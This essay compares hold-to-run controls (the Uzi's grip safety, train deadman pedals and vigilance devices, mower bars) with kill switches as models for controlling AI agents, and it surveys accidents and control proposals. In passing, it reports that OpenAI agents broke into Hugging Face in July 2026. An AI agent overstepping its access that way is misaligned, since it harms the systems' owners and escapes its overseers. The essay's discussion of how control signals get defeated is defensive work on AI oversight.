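# The Uzi's grip safety as a model for switches that let AI agents act only while a person holds them

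## The question and the kinds of switch involved

A hold-to-run control lets a machine run only while a person holds the control. When the person lets go, the machine stops, whether they meant to let go or fainted. With a kill switch, the machine keeps running until somebody notices trouble and presses the switch. Engineers fit both kinds to ordinary machinery.

The Uzi submachine gun has a hold-to-run control in its grip, a lever that the shooter's hand must press for the gun to fire. Most AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting through software tools, accounts or machines, have nothing like it. A person starts the agent, and it works until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Some researchers and engineers think an agent should instead run only while a person keeps sending it a signal. The Uzi's grip safety is a simple model for that idea and may be too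 simple.

A kill switch can fail because nobody presses it. Escalators, for example, have a red stop button that anyone may press. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a death at a transit station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator shortly before five in the morning, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. On July 31 the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. A fellow rider pressed the button, and the woman injured her hand, according to Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026).

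We can learn little from two accidents about how often bystanders act. Perez cites research on public conflicts in which at least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten. But when nobody steps in, the button does nothing. An escalator with a hold-to-run control would not have been running at that hour unless an attendant was there to hold it. It would also need an attendant holding the control all day, which is presumably why nobody builds one. AI agents raise the same difficulty, because much of their value comes from working unattended.

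### The terms

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A simple agent might find a table at a restaurant and reserve it, whereas an ordinary chatbot would only suggest a place to eat. Perez points out that autonomy comes in degrees, from systems that only propose actions for a person to approve to systems that run continuously with a human override as the only check.

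The operator is the person whose job is to supervise the machine or agent at a given moment, whether or not they are paying attention. A bus driver who has fallen asleep is still the operator, and hold-to-run controls exist for such cases.

A familiar hold-to-run control is the bar on a lawn mower's handle. The blade stops when the user lets go of the bar. In its draft standard on machine safety, ISO 12100, the international standards body ISO (2025) distinguishes two kinds of control. A hold-to-run device in the narrow sense both starts the machine and keeps it going, like a car-window button that moves the glass only while someone presses it. An enabling device is an extra control that someone must keep pressed while a separate control starts the machine. The Uzi's lever is closer to an enabling device, since squeezing the grip doesn't fire the gun unless the shooter also pulls the trigger.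 An AI agent would also need an enabling device, because the agent would choose each action while its operator only maintained permission for it to act. Both devices stop the machine when the person lets go, and "hold-to-run control" can refer to either.

The presence signal is whatever the control uses as evidence that the operator is still there, which on the gun is hand pressure. The release is the end of that signal, whether intended or not.

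*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, describes a kill switch as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that seem to be contributing to ongoing harm. An everyday example is the red button on an escalator. A kill switch for an AI system is seldom a single button. *What even is an AI kill switch?*, by Hall, quotes Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, who says that a factory has one big switch for all its machines and that the AI version is still "more of an aspiration than a reality". Some products are nevertheless called kill switches. Okta, a company that manages logins and permissions, offers one for agents. An administrator operates it by hand, disabling the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorizes it. Odd behavior by the agent does not trigger the switch. Credentials the agent already holds keep working until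 they expire or an administrator revokes them.

An approval prompt is a request to permit one action, like the message in which a banking app asks a customer to confirm a payment. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of the software frameworks that developers use to build agents, explains that the agent is supposed to pause so that nothing sensitive goes ahead until the person has decided. The study also tests how well the frameworks ensure this. Silence blocks the action, as it does with a hold-to-run control, but approval covers only that action, while a presence signal permits everything the agent does for as long as the signal lasts.

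A safe state is the condition in which a system should end up after a stop, doing no further harm. Stopping an escalator is usually enough because people can still use it as stairs, although a sudden stop can injure riders. An elevator stopped between floors, however, leaves its passengers stuck. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez complains that the law does not specify what counts as one.

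Each control's effect depends on what has happened to the operator. In the last column below, the operator is watching but wrongly believes that all is well.

| | Operator alert | Operator absent | Connection lost | Operator mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-to-run control | Agent runs; stops when the operator lets go | Agent stops | Agent stops, even if the operator wanted it to go on | Agent keeps running |
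| Kill switch | Agent runs; stops when the operator presses | Agent keeps running unless someone else presses | Agent keeps running; the stop command cannot arrive | Agent keeps running |
| Approval prompt | Agent waits at each prompt for a yes or no | Agent halts at the next prompt | Agent halts at the next prompt | Operator approves the harmful action |

Hold-to-run controls and kill switches differ in effect when the operator is absent or cut off. Either works if the operator is alert, but neither helps if the operator is mistaken, because a person who sees no danger will keep holding a lever or leave a button unpressed.

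Stopping on a lost connection can also halt work that nobody wanted halted, as when the network drops for a moment while the operator sits at the desk. This error is called a false release. The opposite error is a false hold, in which the presence signal continues although nobody is in command, as when someone ties the mower's bar to its handle. The agent then keeps running after the operator has gone, so the control loses its whole advantage over a kill switch.

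### The case for letting permission lapse

Supporters of hold-to-run controls point to how much people have to do before a kill switch works. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, before ordering an AI system shut down, an official would need to find out where the incident comes from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them. Someone must then verify that the stop worked. The system keeps acting in the meantime. A hold-to-run control moves most of this work to the design stage, and after that a stop needs no decision from anyone.

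The forum post *Dead switches as AI safety tools* argues that a dead switch does not require anyone to detect a threat and react to it, because the switch fires unless someone checks in and confirms that all is well. The post suggests a mechanical timer on the power supply of a cluster of AI processors. If no human resets the timer, it cuts the power, whether the operators are dead, locked out of the building or on holiday.

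A remote kill switch needs a working link to deliver its stop message, and that link may fail in an emergency. With a hold-to-run control, the machine stops if the link breaks. Nitzberg proposes building this into data-center chips, so that each chip would operate only if it received a message from the authorities every minute. Engineers call such a message a heartbeat. It is sent at fixed intervals to show that the sender is still running or still consents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a similar, earlier proposal, made in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that run only with a valid "operating license".

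The same reasoning applies to the credentials, or digital keys, that an agent normally uses to open accounts and services. If these never expire, someone has to remember to revoke them. A lease is a permission that expires after a set time unless someone renews it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that credentials that are short-lived or renewed by a heartbeat (a regular signal) limit how long an agent keeps its authority after losing its controller. Where agents start other agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends time limits, so that an agent left without its parent shuts down on its own.

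There is some evidence that people often fail to stop AI systems when stopping them requires someone to act. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept for analysis. This is better evidence of the problem with kill switches than of hold-to-run controls as the solution, because the incidents include deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, where it is hard to say who would have been holding the switch. Hold-to-run controls are more promising for agents and physical machines. When a stop was possible in those cases but did not happen, the technical capacity to stop was mostly what was missing, and a hold-to-run control would at least provide that capacity.

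Companies have less incentive to use hold-to-run controls than supporters suggest. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall that companies have little reason to use a kill switch, even one that is trivial to build, since a shutdown loses them business. A hold-to-run control makes the operator work to keep the agent running, but an operator who would lose money by pressing a button would also lose money by letting go of a lever. The forum post also argues that companies confident in their own models should readily accept such switches because they don't expect them to be triggered. This overlooks the work of checking in for as long as the agent runs, even on days when nothing goes wrong.

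Some arrangements fall between the two kinds. Under a procedure that OpenAI adopted after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. According to Axios, the staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. If they are still unsure by then, the activity stops, as it would with a hold-to-run control. But the procedure starts only with an alert, so the agent keeps running if the monitor misses a danger.

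The question is a practical one in 2026 because agents now run unattended for long periods. Anthropic found that at the start of the year a typical stretch of work by its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) described customers whose research agents work through the night, and the company was making an automated check the default in place of approval prompts. But most current proposals, including the AI Kill Switch Act now before Congress, concern switches that somebody has to decide to use.

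*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of failures between people and agents, found that products let users hand over authority but gave them almost no way to limit it. Where a limiting control existed, it usually turned off the whole capability. The design company Figma, for example, responded to trouble with one of its AI features by disabling it for everyone. A hold-to-run control could be much narrower, because letting go need stop only the agent that the operator was supervising.

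### Five questions about any such control

Whether a hold-to-run control could do this job depends on details that the word "switch" hides.

1. What is sensed? The Uzi's grip responds to the pressure of a hand. The operator of a software agent has no grip to squeeze, and a program can send a heartbeat as easily as a person can.

2. How fast does the stop work? Nitzberg's chips could run for up to a minute after the last message, and one example in the forum post allows a week. Either may be too long for an agent that takes many actions a minute.

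3. What is blocked? Somewhere there has to be an enforcement point, a part through which an action must pass and where the control can block it. An agent may have several routes to the same result. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* gives the case of a credential that has already created another credential, so that canceling the original closes only one of them.

4. What state is left? A gun that does not fire usually leaves things as they were. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave some in the old place, some in the new, and nobody sure which copy is current.

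5. Who holds the control? A shooter holds their own gun. An agent may have a user, an employer, a developer and a government that all want a hand on the lever, and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that lawmakers who want kill switches have yet to make clear who would pull the trigger.

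## How the Uzi's grip safety works and what it leaves unprotected

The Uzi is a compact Israeli submachine gun that fires pistol cartridges one at a time or in a continuous burst. Major Uziel Gal of the Israeli army designed it around 1950. By 1970 it was the submachine gun most widely on sale outside the communist countries, according to Steele's report for American police chiefs that year, *Submachine Guns in Police Work*.

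The Uzi's grip safety is a small lever at the back of the pistol grip. It looks like a button, and the palm presses it in when grasping the grip firmly, according to Small Arms Survey's *Uzi (& later variants)*, an identification sheet for weapons researchers. A spring pushes it back out when the hand lets go. The Uzi needed this safety more than most guns do because it fires from an open bolt.

### Firing from an open bolt

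The bolt is a heavy block of steel that closes the back end of the barrel. In most modern pistols and rifles, the bolt is already shut behind a cartridge when the shooter pulls the trigger, and the trigger only releases a hammer or a pin. In an open-bolt gun, the barrel is still empty at that moment, and a catch called the sear holds the bolt at the rear of the gun with a compressed spring behind it.

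The *Uzi SMG Operation Manual*, adapted from the factory manual of FN, a Belgian company that made the gun under license, describes how the gun fires. Pulling the trigger lowers the sear, and the spring drives the bolt forward. After about 25 millimeters, the underside of the bolt meets the top cartridge in the magazine and pushes it forward, and a ramp guides the bullet into the barrel. When the bolt reaches the end of its travel, the firing pin in its face strikes the base of the cartridge and fires it.

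The burning powder then drives the bullet forward and the bolt back. Nothing locks the bolt shut, but it is heavy enough to keep the barrel closed until the bullet has left. As the bolt moves back, it pulls out and ejects the empty case and compresses the spring again. If the shooter has chosen single shots, the sear catches the bolt at the rear. If the shooter has chosen automatic fire, the sear stays down and the bolt flies forward to fire another round. The manual gives the rate as 650 rounds a minute, or nearly eleven a second.

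Designers of cheap wartime guns liked this arrangement because it needs few parts. Between bursts, it also keeps cartridges out of the hot barrel, where the heat could set one off. But loading and firing are a single movement, so if the bolt runs forward over a loaded magazine, the gun fires, even if no one has touched the trigger.

### How a fall can fire the gun

A fall can set the bolt moving in two ways. The first can happen when the gun is ready to fire, with the bolt at the rear. The impact may shake the bolt off the sear, and the spring then drives it forward.

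The gun can also fire if it is dropped with the bolt forward and the chamber empty, which is easier to overlook because the gun seems harmless in that state. If it lands on its rear end, the gun stops, but the heavy bolt keeps moving backward for a moment and compresses the spring. If the bolt travels past the top cartridge but not far enough for the sear to catch it, the spring drives it forward again, and it picks up the cartridge and fires it.

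The best-known gun with this fault was the British Sten, which the Allies produced in the millions during the Second World War. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Sten Gun* describes it as prone to firing accidentally, especially when dropped, and unpopular with soldiers for that reason. The Museum of Technology's *WWII Sten Gun Mk 2, 1941* attributes the danger to dropping the gun while it was cocked, with the bolt held at the rear. But the safety that the makers eventually added could also lock the bolt in its closed position, so they must have been worried about the rebound as well. Pitt Rivers Museum's *Sten (1997.43.2)* lists accidental discharge among the gun's major disadvantages. These sources don't establish how often dropped Stens fired, but they do show that the problem was well known by the time Gal designed the Uzi.

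### What the lever blocks

The Uzi's grip safety guards against both kinds of accident by locking the sear in place. The sear has two lugs that fit into notches in the bolt, which has separate notches for its forward and rear positions. When no hand is pressing the lever, an arm at its front end blocks the lugs from leaving their notches.

When the bolt is forward, the lugs sit in notches midway along it, so the bolt can't move back and a fall can't make it rebound. When the bolt is at the rear, the lugs sit in the front notches, and the same arm keeps the bolt from going forward. According to the manual, this guards against a shock, a fall and an accidental pull on the trigger. Squeezing the grip moves the arm clear of the lugs, and the trigger can then lower the sear.

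The Uzi's bolt is a good place to enforce the grip safety because it is the only part that has to be stopped. It loads the cartridge, closes the barrel and carries the firing pin, so the gun can't fire while the bolt stays still.

Releasing the grip safety does not unload or uncock the gun. If a shooter drops a cocked Uzi, the bolt should stay at the rear with its spring compressed and any remaining cartridges still in the magazine, so the next person to pick it up holds a weapon that is ready to fire.

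Because the grip safety also blocks the closed bolt, the shooter has to press the grip with one hand while drawing back the cocking handle with the other. Pressing the grip turns the safety off. If the shooter's fingers then slip from the handle before the sear catches the bolt, the bolt can run forward and fire the gun. Steele describes the remedy on later guns, a row of serrations under the cover that catch the bolt if cocking stops partway.

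### The selector does a different job

The Uzi has a second safety, a thumb lever on the left side above the grip, which also selects the kind of fire. The forward position gives automatic fire, and the middle position gives single shots. In the rear position, marked S for safe, part of the lever sits under the trigger and stops it from moving.

The selector stays where the shooter leaves it, so the shooter can forget to set it to safe, whereas the grip safety re-engages by itself whenever the shooter lets go. But the grip safety doesn't protect people while someone is holding the gun, so the manual's loading drill relies on the selector. The soldier sets the selector to safe, takes hold of the grip with a finger outside the trigger guard, and only then inserts the magazine and draws back the bolt.

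In practice, the grip safety may be the only safety in use. Under Steele's model procedure for police departments, officers carry open-bolt guns with the bolt closed and the selector on single shots. On an Uzi carried that way, the selector does not block the trigger, and the grip safety is the main protection against a shot fired as the bolt rebounds.

The selector has not always been reliable either. According to the manual, the original version occasionally allowed a burst when it was set to single shots, and the makers changed it.

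### Earlier grip safeties

Handguns had grip safeties decades before the Uzi. Carl Ehbets, who worked for the gunmaker Colt, applied for a patent in 1907 on a lever in the grip of an automatic pistol and received it two years later. In *Safety device for firearms*, Ehbets (1909) wanted to prevent shots from careless handling and from drops. A pistol that landed on its hammer could drive the firing pin into the cartridge. If it landed on its muzzle, the loose firing pin could fly forward under its own momentum.

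Locking the sear would not prevent the second possibility, because the pin could reach the cartridge without the sear moving. Ehbets therefore made his lever lock the firing pin as well. He also wanted the device to work without any attention from the shooter, so that the pistol would become ready when someone grasped it to fire and safe again when they let go.

The first submachine gun with a grip safety seems to have been the Italian TZ-45. A factory in Cremona made about 6,000 of them near the end of the Second World War. According to Forgotten Weapons, a website on the history of firearms, the TZ-45's safety locked the bolt in both positions, as the Uzi's does, so soldiers had to press the safety even to cock the gun. Most later designers who used grip safeties let the bolt move back freely for cocking. The Uzi's stricter design is less convenient, but it also protects against the rebound.

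### Can a dropped Uzi still fire?

The mechanism should keep a dropped Uzi from firing if the parts are sound and nobody is touching the grip. This is an inference from the design, based mostly on the manufacturer's description.

The grip safety can prevent an accidental shot only if the hand has left the gun. A person who trips while carrying an Uzi may well clutch it harder, which keeps the lever pressed in at impact and leaves the lugs free to move. Only the sear, and the selector if the person has set it to safe, would then prevent a shot.

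The grip safety also depends on metal parts keeping their shape. Early Stens with bronze bolts were especially likely to fire when dropped, because the edge that rested on the sear wore down. The Uzi's sear and notches can wear too. One owner of an American-made copy reported that when he pulled the trigger without pressing the grip safety, the bolt stayed at the rear, as it should. But when he later squeezed the grip without touching the trigger, the bolt ran forward. Other owners suspected a worn sear or a loose cover, either of which could have let the bolt creep partly over the catch. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how a block can delay an action without canceling it, so that the action happens when someone next squeezes the grip.

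The manual describes the lever as either pressed or not, but a small, cold or badly placed hand may also press it only partway. According to a page on Fandom, a fan-edited site, the gun malfunctions unless the lever is fully pressed. This is weak evidence, and it leaves unclear whether the gun fails to fire or does something worse. If it only fails to fire, the result is a false release, which is dangerous in a fight, though only annoying on a range.

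The hardest case is a burst, whose end the manual attributes entirely to the trigger. While the shooter presses the trigger, the sear stays down and the bolt keeps cycling. When the shooter releases it, the sear springs up and catches the bolt at the rear. In this explanation, the grip safety matters only at the start, because the hand has to press it before the trigger will work. Some descriptions of the gun, however, say that one purpose of the grip safety is to stop the gun firing when the shooter loses hold of the grip.

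If the palm came off the grip while a finger still held the trigger back, the arm of the safety would spring toward a sear that was already down. It might push the sear up and stop the next shot, or it might come to rest against the sear while the gun went on firing. The manual's description fits either outcome. In most drops the difference would not matter, because a hand that leaves the grip usually releases the trigger too.

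*Misuse of the Uzi Sub-Machinegun Selector*, a paper for forensic firearms examiners, describes a fully functional Uzi that could keep firing after the shooter released the trigger, because the shooter had ignored the manufacturer's instructions. The paper covers the trigger and the selector, so it does not show what happens when the palm leaves the grip.

Releasing the grip safety also can't stop a shot once the bolt has passed the sear. In single-shot fire, the linkage frees the sear from the trigger, and the sear catches the bolt after the shot, which prevents the next one. On the full-size Uzi, at most one more round, which can still kill someone, fires after the person lets go.

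### The deaths in Massachusetts and Arizona

In both of the following accidents, a child was firing a smaller version of the Uzi. According to Small Arms Survey, the Mini-Uzi and the Micro-Uzi have the same kind of grip safety as the original. None of the news accounts suggests that the grip safety was faulty.

In October 2008, an eight-year-old boy at a gun fair in Westfield, Massachusetts, was shooting at a pumpkin when his gun recoiled. He lost control of it and fatally shot himself in the head. The gun was a 9mm Micro Uzi, according to District Attorney William Bennett in CBS News' *Top Cop Indicted In Boy's Uzi Shooting*. The boy weighed 66 pounds and had never fired an automatic weapon. His father had chosen the gun for him after others said it was safe, and the person helping him was fifteen.

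The gun's small size and high rate of fire made the muzzle more likely to swing toward the boy's face, though Bennett pointed out that a bigger gun might have looked more dangerous to a parent. CBS News gives no indication that the boy had dropped the gun.

In August 2014 a nine-year-old girl accidentally killed her instructor, Charles Vacca, at a range in White Hills, Arizona. Vacca had her fire single shots, then switched the Uzi to automatic, stepped back and let her hold it by herself. The recoil wrenched the gun upward, and a bullet struck him in the head. Schwartz (2014), in *Girl who fatally shot Arizona gun instructor said weapon was too powerful*, reported that she told her mother immediately afterward that the gun was too much for her and had hurt her shoulder. The sheriff's office called the death an industrial accident, and prosecutors brought no charges.

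News accounts of the sheriff's report leave some doubt about whether the girl was still holding the gun when it killed Vacca. According to the Associated Press's *Girl said Uzi was too much for her* (2014), the gun rose, a bullet hit Vacca, and the girl then dropped the gun. But UPI (2014) reported that she dropped it as soon as the burst began, and that another instructor saw the recoil send it into the air while it was still firing. Taken literally, UPI's account would mean that the gun fired with nobody holding it, which both the trigger and the grip safety should have prevented.

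The instructor described the accident less dramatically in ABC News Radio's *Uzi Was ‘Too Much,’ Girl Said After Fatal Gun Range Accident* (2014), saying that the weapon went up and "crossed the path where Charles had his head". That could easily describe a gun swinging upward in a child's hands. The video her family took ends before the fatal shot. The girl was probably still holding the gun, but the accounts don't prove it, and we can't learn from this accident what an Uzi does when someone loses the grip during a burst.

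The state's workplace-safety inspectors concluded that the bullet would have missed Vacca if he had stood directly behind the girl with his right hand placed to take control of the weapon, which they identified as a mini-Uzi, according to Phoenix New Times' *No Serious Violations at Gun Range Where 9-Year-Old Fatally Shot Instructor*. Dave Workman, a gun-magazine editor who had watched the video, told The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington State, that he thought Vacca had put his left hand under the weapon to help her control it. But an automatic weapon tends to climb, and a hand underneath does little to hold it down.

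The inspectors also found that tour guides, who were not firearms instructors, had been recommending which guns visitors should fire. One instructor had declined to teach the girl. According to the Associated Press's *Safety suggestions follow shooting involving girl with Uzi*, the agency advised having a safety officer on site, limiting the weapons that certain shooters may use, and making sure people are comfortable with a gun before setting it to automatic. All of these measures depend on somebody judging whether the shooter can manage the gun, which a grip safety can't do.

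### Pressure is not control

The lever senses a squeeze, which Gal used as a sign that somebody was in command of the gun. This works well when the gun is lying on the floor, because nobody is squeezing it or in command of it. It also works when a twig or a strap catches the trigger. But a child whose gun is climbing out of control may still be gripping it with all her strength. She is there, awake and trying to do as she was told, so the presence signal is genuine, but it is a false hold because she no longer controls where the bullets go.

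Fear may make this worse. A startled person can clench instead of letting go, and a tighter grip keeps the lever pressed just as a calm one does. Designers of hand-held controls for industrial robots have had to deal with the same reflex.

The makers also carried the grip safety over to lighter Uzis that were harder to control. On those guns, a hand on the grip was weaker evidence that the shooter could manage the weapon. According to the factory manual, the weight and balance of the full-size Uzi practically eliminate any upward jerk, and Steele also found it easy to control in automatic fire. The full-size gun weighs 3.5 kilograms, while Small Arms Survey gives 2.65 kilograms for the Mini-Uzi and 2.5 for the Micro-Uzi. The lighter guns also fire faster. Bennett put the Micro-Uzi's rate at 1,700 rounds a minute, though other figures are nearer 1,200. If a shooter takes a quarter of a second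 to notice trouble and let go, the full-size gun fires about three rounds in that time, compared with seven for the Micro-Uzi at Bennett's rate.

The same thing could happen with an AI agent. An operator might sincerely keep up a signal of consent while the agent works through one file at a time, and do the same when a newer agent changes thousands of files a minute. But with the newer agent, the operator would have little idea what they were consenting to.

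## Hold-to-run controls on trains, lawn mowers and industrial robots

Trains, lawn mowers and industrial robots also use hold-to-run controls. The Uzi's lever mostly keeps a bolt from starting to move, but letting go of the control on these machines has to stop something that is already moving, so the speed of the stop matters more. Each machine also has its own version of the false hold, which engineers have spent decades trying to prevent.

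### Trains and the accident at Waterfall

ARTC, the company that runs Australia's interstate rail network, calls the hold-to-run control on a train a deadman device. The driver usually keeps pressure on a handle or pedal, and if the pressure stops, the device cuts the power and applies the emergency brakes.

The Tangara, an electric train that entered service in New South Wales in 1988, had two hold-to-run controls. Drivers could keep the train running either by resting one or both feet on a pedal or by twisting the handle of the power lever and holding it there. The pedal had to stay in a middle position, and too little or too much pressure would apply the brakes.

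On 31 January 2003, a four-car Tangara train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, with 47 passengers, a driver and a guard. Nobody had ever switched on its data recorders, so the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* reconstructed the journey from signal records. About twenty seconds after departure, the driver applied full power, and the power stayed on. About seventy seconds later, the train entered a curve at about 117 kilometers an hour. The speed limit there was 60, and the train would overturn at about 110. It rolled over and struck a rock cutting, and the driver and six passengers died.

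The investigators thought an existing medical condition had very probably incapacitated the driver. A Special Commission of Inquiry determined that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest. The commission also found that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal in the set position after he collapsed, according to a summary in the catalog Research Data Australia.

The pedal was in working order and passed its tests after the accident. Investigators then found that, on the Tangaras they examined, a driver had to press with a force equal to the weight of about nine kilograms to set the pedal, which stayed set until the force fell to between four and five and a half kilograms. This gap lets an alert driver shift a foot without triggering an emergency stop, but it also makes it easier for a limp leg to hold the pedal down. State Rail, the public operator, had never specified a minimum force at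 which the pedal must release.

To check the explanation, the investigators had three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight pretend to be unconscious in a train simulator, then repeated some of the tests in the unused cab of a moving Tangara. A person heavier than 110 kilograms, with both feet well forward, held the pedal in position without trying. A volunteer of the driver's build could hold it with one foot and crossed legs, or with a knee or foot wedged under the fittings. The twist handle sometimes stayed in position too, but the investigators couldn't repeat that result reliably. This difference makes sense because keeping a handle twisted normally takes muscular effort, while an unconscious person's leg still puts weight on the pedal. Since the train accepted either signal, a failure in either control could defeat the safeguard.

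State Rail had known about the problem for more than fourteen years. In November 1988 one of its instructors warned in a memo that a driver who rested both feet toward the front of the pedal could hold it down with leg weight alone. The manufacturer replied two years later that it could not reproduce the effect. In 1991 it accepted that the effect was theoretically possible, but only for a driver heavier than 115 kilograms. The driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kilograms. The NSW Ministry of Transport found many letters and risk assessments from the years in between, but no evidence that anyone had made the pedal safer.

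Routine maintenance was unlikely to reveal the fault. The only documented check, every 90 days, was for an engineer to press the pedal with a foot until a light came on. This confirmed that the pedal responded to a driver, but didn't test whether it would release under a driver who had collapsed.

Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose. Drivers told the investigators that colleagues wedged the stick of a red signal flag between the desk and the pedal. The investigators looked under the desks of 29 other Tangara cars and found matching wear marks in every one. In eight, someone had added a gum-like substance, apparently to keep the stick from slipping. Maintenance workers may have made some of the marks, but the investigators thought drivers were the more likely cause. They had no evidence that the driver at Waterfall had ever wedged the pedal. Drivers had complained that using the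 pedal caused injuries resembling repetitive strain, and a flagstick would have let them rest their legs.

State Rail's other defense was the guard, who rode at the back and could apply the emergency brakes, in effect a kill switch. To use them in time, he would have had to notice that the train was going too fast, conclude that the driver was not going to slow down, probably try to reach him by intercom or bell, and then act, all in little more than a minute. He realized something was wrong only when the train failed to brake at the usual place, which was too late. His training had not covered how to recognize a speeding train, and he was probably very tired. Both kinds of control failed on the same stretch of track, because there was still pressure on the pedal and nobody applied the emergency brakes.

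### Asking the driver to respond again

An incapacitated driver's weight or a stick can hold down a dead-man's pedal, so railways added vigilance devices, which require a fresh response at intervals. *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (Peter, Fuchs and colleagues, 1983) describes the version on West German locomotives. The driver keeps a pedal or button pressed but has to release it briefly at least every 35 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a lamp lights after 30 seconds, a horn sounds two and a half seconds later, and the train brakes at 35 seconds, so a stick wedged on the pedal can't keep the train moving. The train also brakes if the driver stays off the pedal for more than five seconds.

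A vigilance device could have prevented the Waterfall accident. Experts for the Special Commission concluded that the kind already fitted to some of the state's intercity trains, which took account of the train's speed and the driver's actions, would have braked the train below its overturning speed before the curve. The train needed to slow by only about ten kilometers an hour. But the NSW Ministry of Transport warned that simpler vigilance devices need at least 60 seconds to complete their cycle, and that on another line a train might reach a dangerous curve sooner. The ministry therefore did not accept vigilance devices as a completely reliable substitute for the pedal.

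These devices are much less effective when the driver is merely drowsy. Peter and colleagues interviewed about 50 drivers, who said that operating the device became "second nature" after several months. Some described drivers who, with their eyes closed or while snoring, still worked the pedal several times before the horn first sounded.

The researchers then tried to reproduce this in a laboratory. In sessions lasting 160 minutes, subjects sat in a dark, silent chamber with their eyes closed and operated a real SIFA pedal while electrodes recorded their brain activity. One subject's recording showed long periods of drowsiness that deepened into light sleep, but the subject still released the pedal at intervals well below 20 seconds and never received a warning.

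The recordings also suggest that the subjects were waking for a few seconds at a time, in rhythm with the device, and then falling back asleep. Brain activity typical of waking appeared shortly before the foot moved and faded afterward. Each response was in a sense genuine, because the subject was briefly awake to make it, but the researchers thought people in this state would be extremely unlikely to react properly to anything unexpected.

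The paper presents sample recordings, so it doesn't show how common this is, and the subjects had nothing to drive. The group's earlier experiments in cars partly make up for that. On monotonous roads at night, people's driving got markedly worse, while even untrained subjects kept operating a simulated SIFA satisfactorily. Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*, also found that train drivers develop a spontaneous rhythm that lets them operate such a device correctly at low levels of alertness. But the two teams overlap, so this is not independent confirmation.

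The drivers Peter's team interviewed said most emergency stops happened at low speed and during switching, when the driver was too busy to attend to the pedal. The device therefore tended to interrupt drivers who were concentrating on their work rather than drowsy ones.

Even an awake train crew can respond to a vigilance system without paying attention. In 1997 two freight trains collided in New South Wales after one crew passed signals at danger. The crew had to press a button at least once every 60 seconds. If nobody did, a light flashed, then a bell rang, and finally the brakes came on. *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives* (Haworth, Regan and Larsson, 2000) reports that the crew kept acknowledging the system until a collision was inevitable. Haworth and colleagues concluded that crews could press the button largely automatically. They recommended improvements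 that they expected to reduce, but not eliminate, the risk of another such collision.

A driver's response to a vigilance device is thus good evidence that the driver is conscious but weak evidence that the driver is watching the track. The correct response is the same whatever lies ahead, so a driver can give it out of habit. It is harder to rely on habit alone when the device also monitors the driver's normal use of the controls. Makers of partly automated cars have had the same problem with drivers who keep a hand on the wheel while thinking about something else.

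Australia's transport safety bureau, the ATSB, noted while investigating an earlier accident that the weight of a driver's lower leg can hold a foot pedal in position. But it also cautioned that vigilance devices might work less well on a city railway, where trains run close together and drivers have more to do.

The Special Commission recommended that every train have at least two independent engineering defenses against a driver's incapacity. According to ONRSR's *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), the state government replied that all but one class of its passenger trains already had them, in some combination of deadman controls, vigilance devices and trainstops, which brake a train that passes a red signal. Any one of these independent defenses can stop the train, whereas holding either the pedal or the handle could keep the Tangara moving, so one false hold was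 enough to defeat its system.

A trainstop also has the advantage of responding to the train's position, so it works without any evidence about the driver. The Commission went further and recommended automatic train protection, which can enforce speed limits whatever the driver does. Thirteen years later, in 2018, the regulator still listed that recommendation as open.

### The bar on the lawn mower

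The bar on a mower's handle has a simpler function than a train's pedal. The US rule for walk-behind mowers with rotary blades, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Walk-behind rotary power mower controls* (2026), allows the blade to run only if the operator activates a control and stays in continuous contact with it. When the operator lets go, the blade must stop completely within three seconds. The standard applies to rotary mowers made after June 30, 1982 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015).

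The federal requirements for walk-behind mowers are meant to reduce cuts and amputations, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's summary, *Requirements for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers, 16 C.F.R. Part 1205*. *Lawnmower Safety Standards*, a guide from Louisiana State University's AgCenter, explains that the brake protects an operator who leaves the handle and comes close to the blade. The guide also describes a second control, often a thumb lever, that the operator has to use before the bar will engage, so leaning on the bar alone shouldn't start the blade.

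Three seconds is a compromise. A person walking briskly covers about four meters in that time, farther than the distance from the handle to the blade, so someone in a hurry could still reach the blade before it stops. But people usually have to walk around the machine, bend down and reach underneath, and by then the blade should have stopped.

The bar also protects the operator in a way that doesn't depend on timing, because hands that are holding it cannot be under the mower. A distracted operator who holds the bar is protected from losing a finger just as well as an attentive one. The pedal on a train is meant to indicate the driver's state of mind, and is poor evidence of it, whereas the bar on a mower mainly indicates where the operator's hands are.

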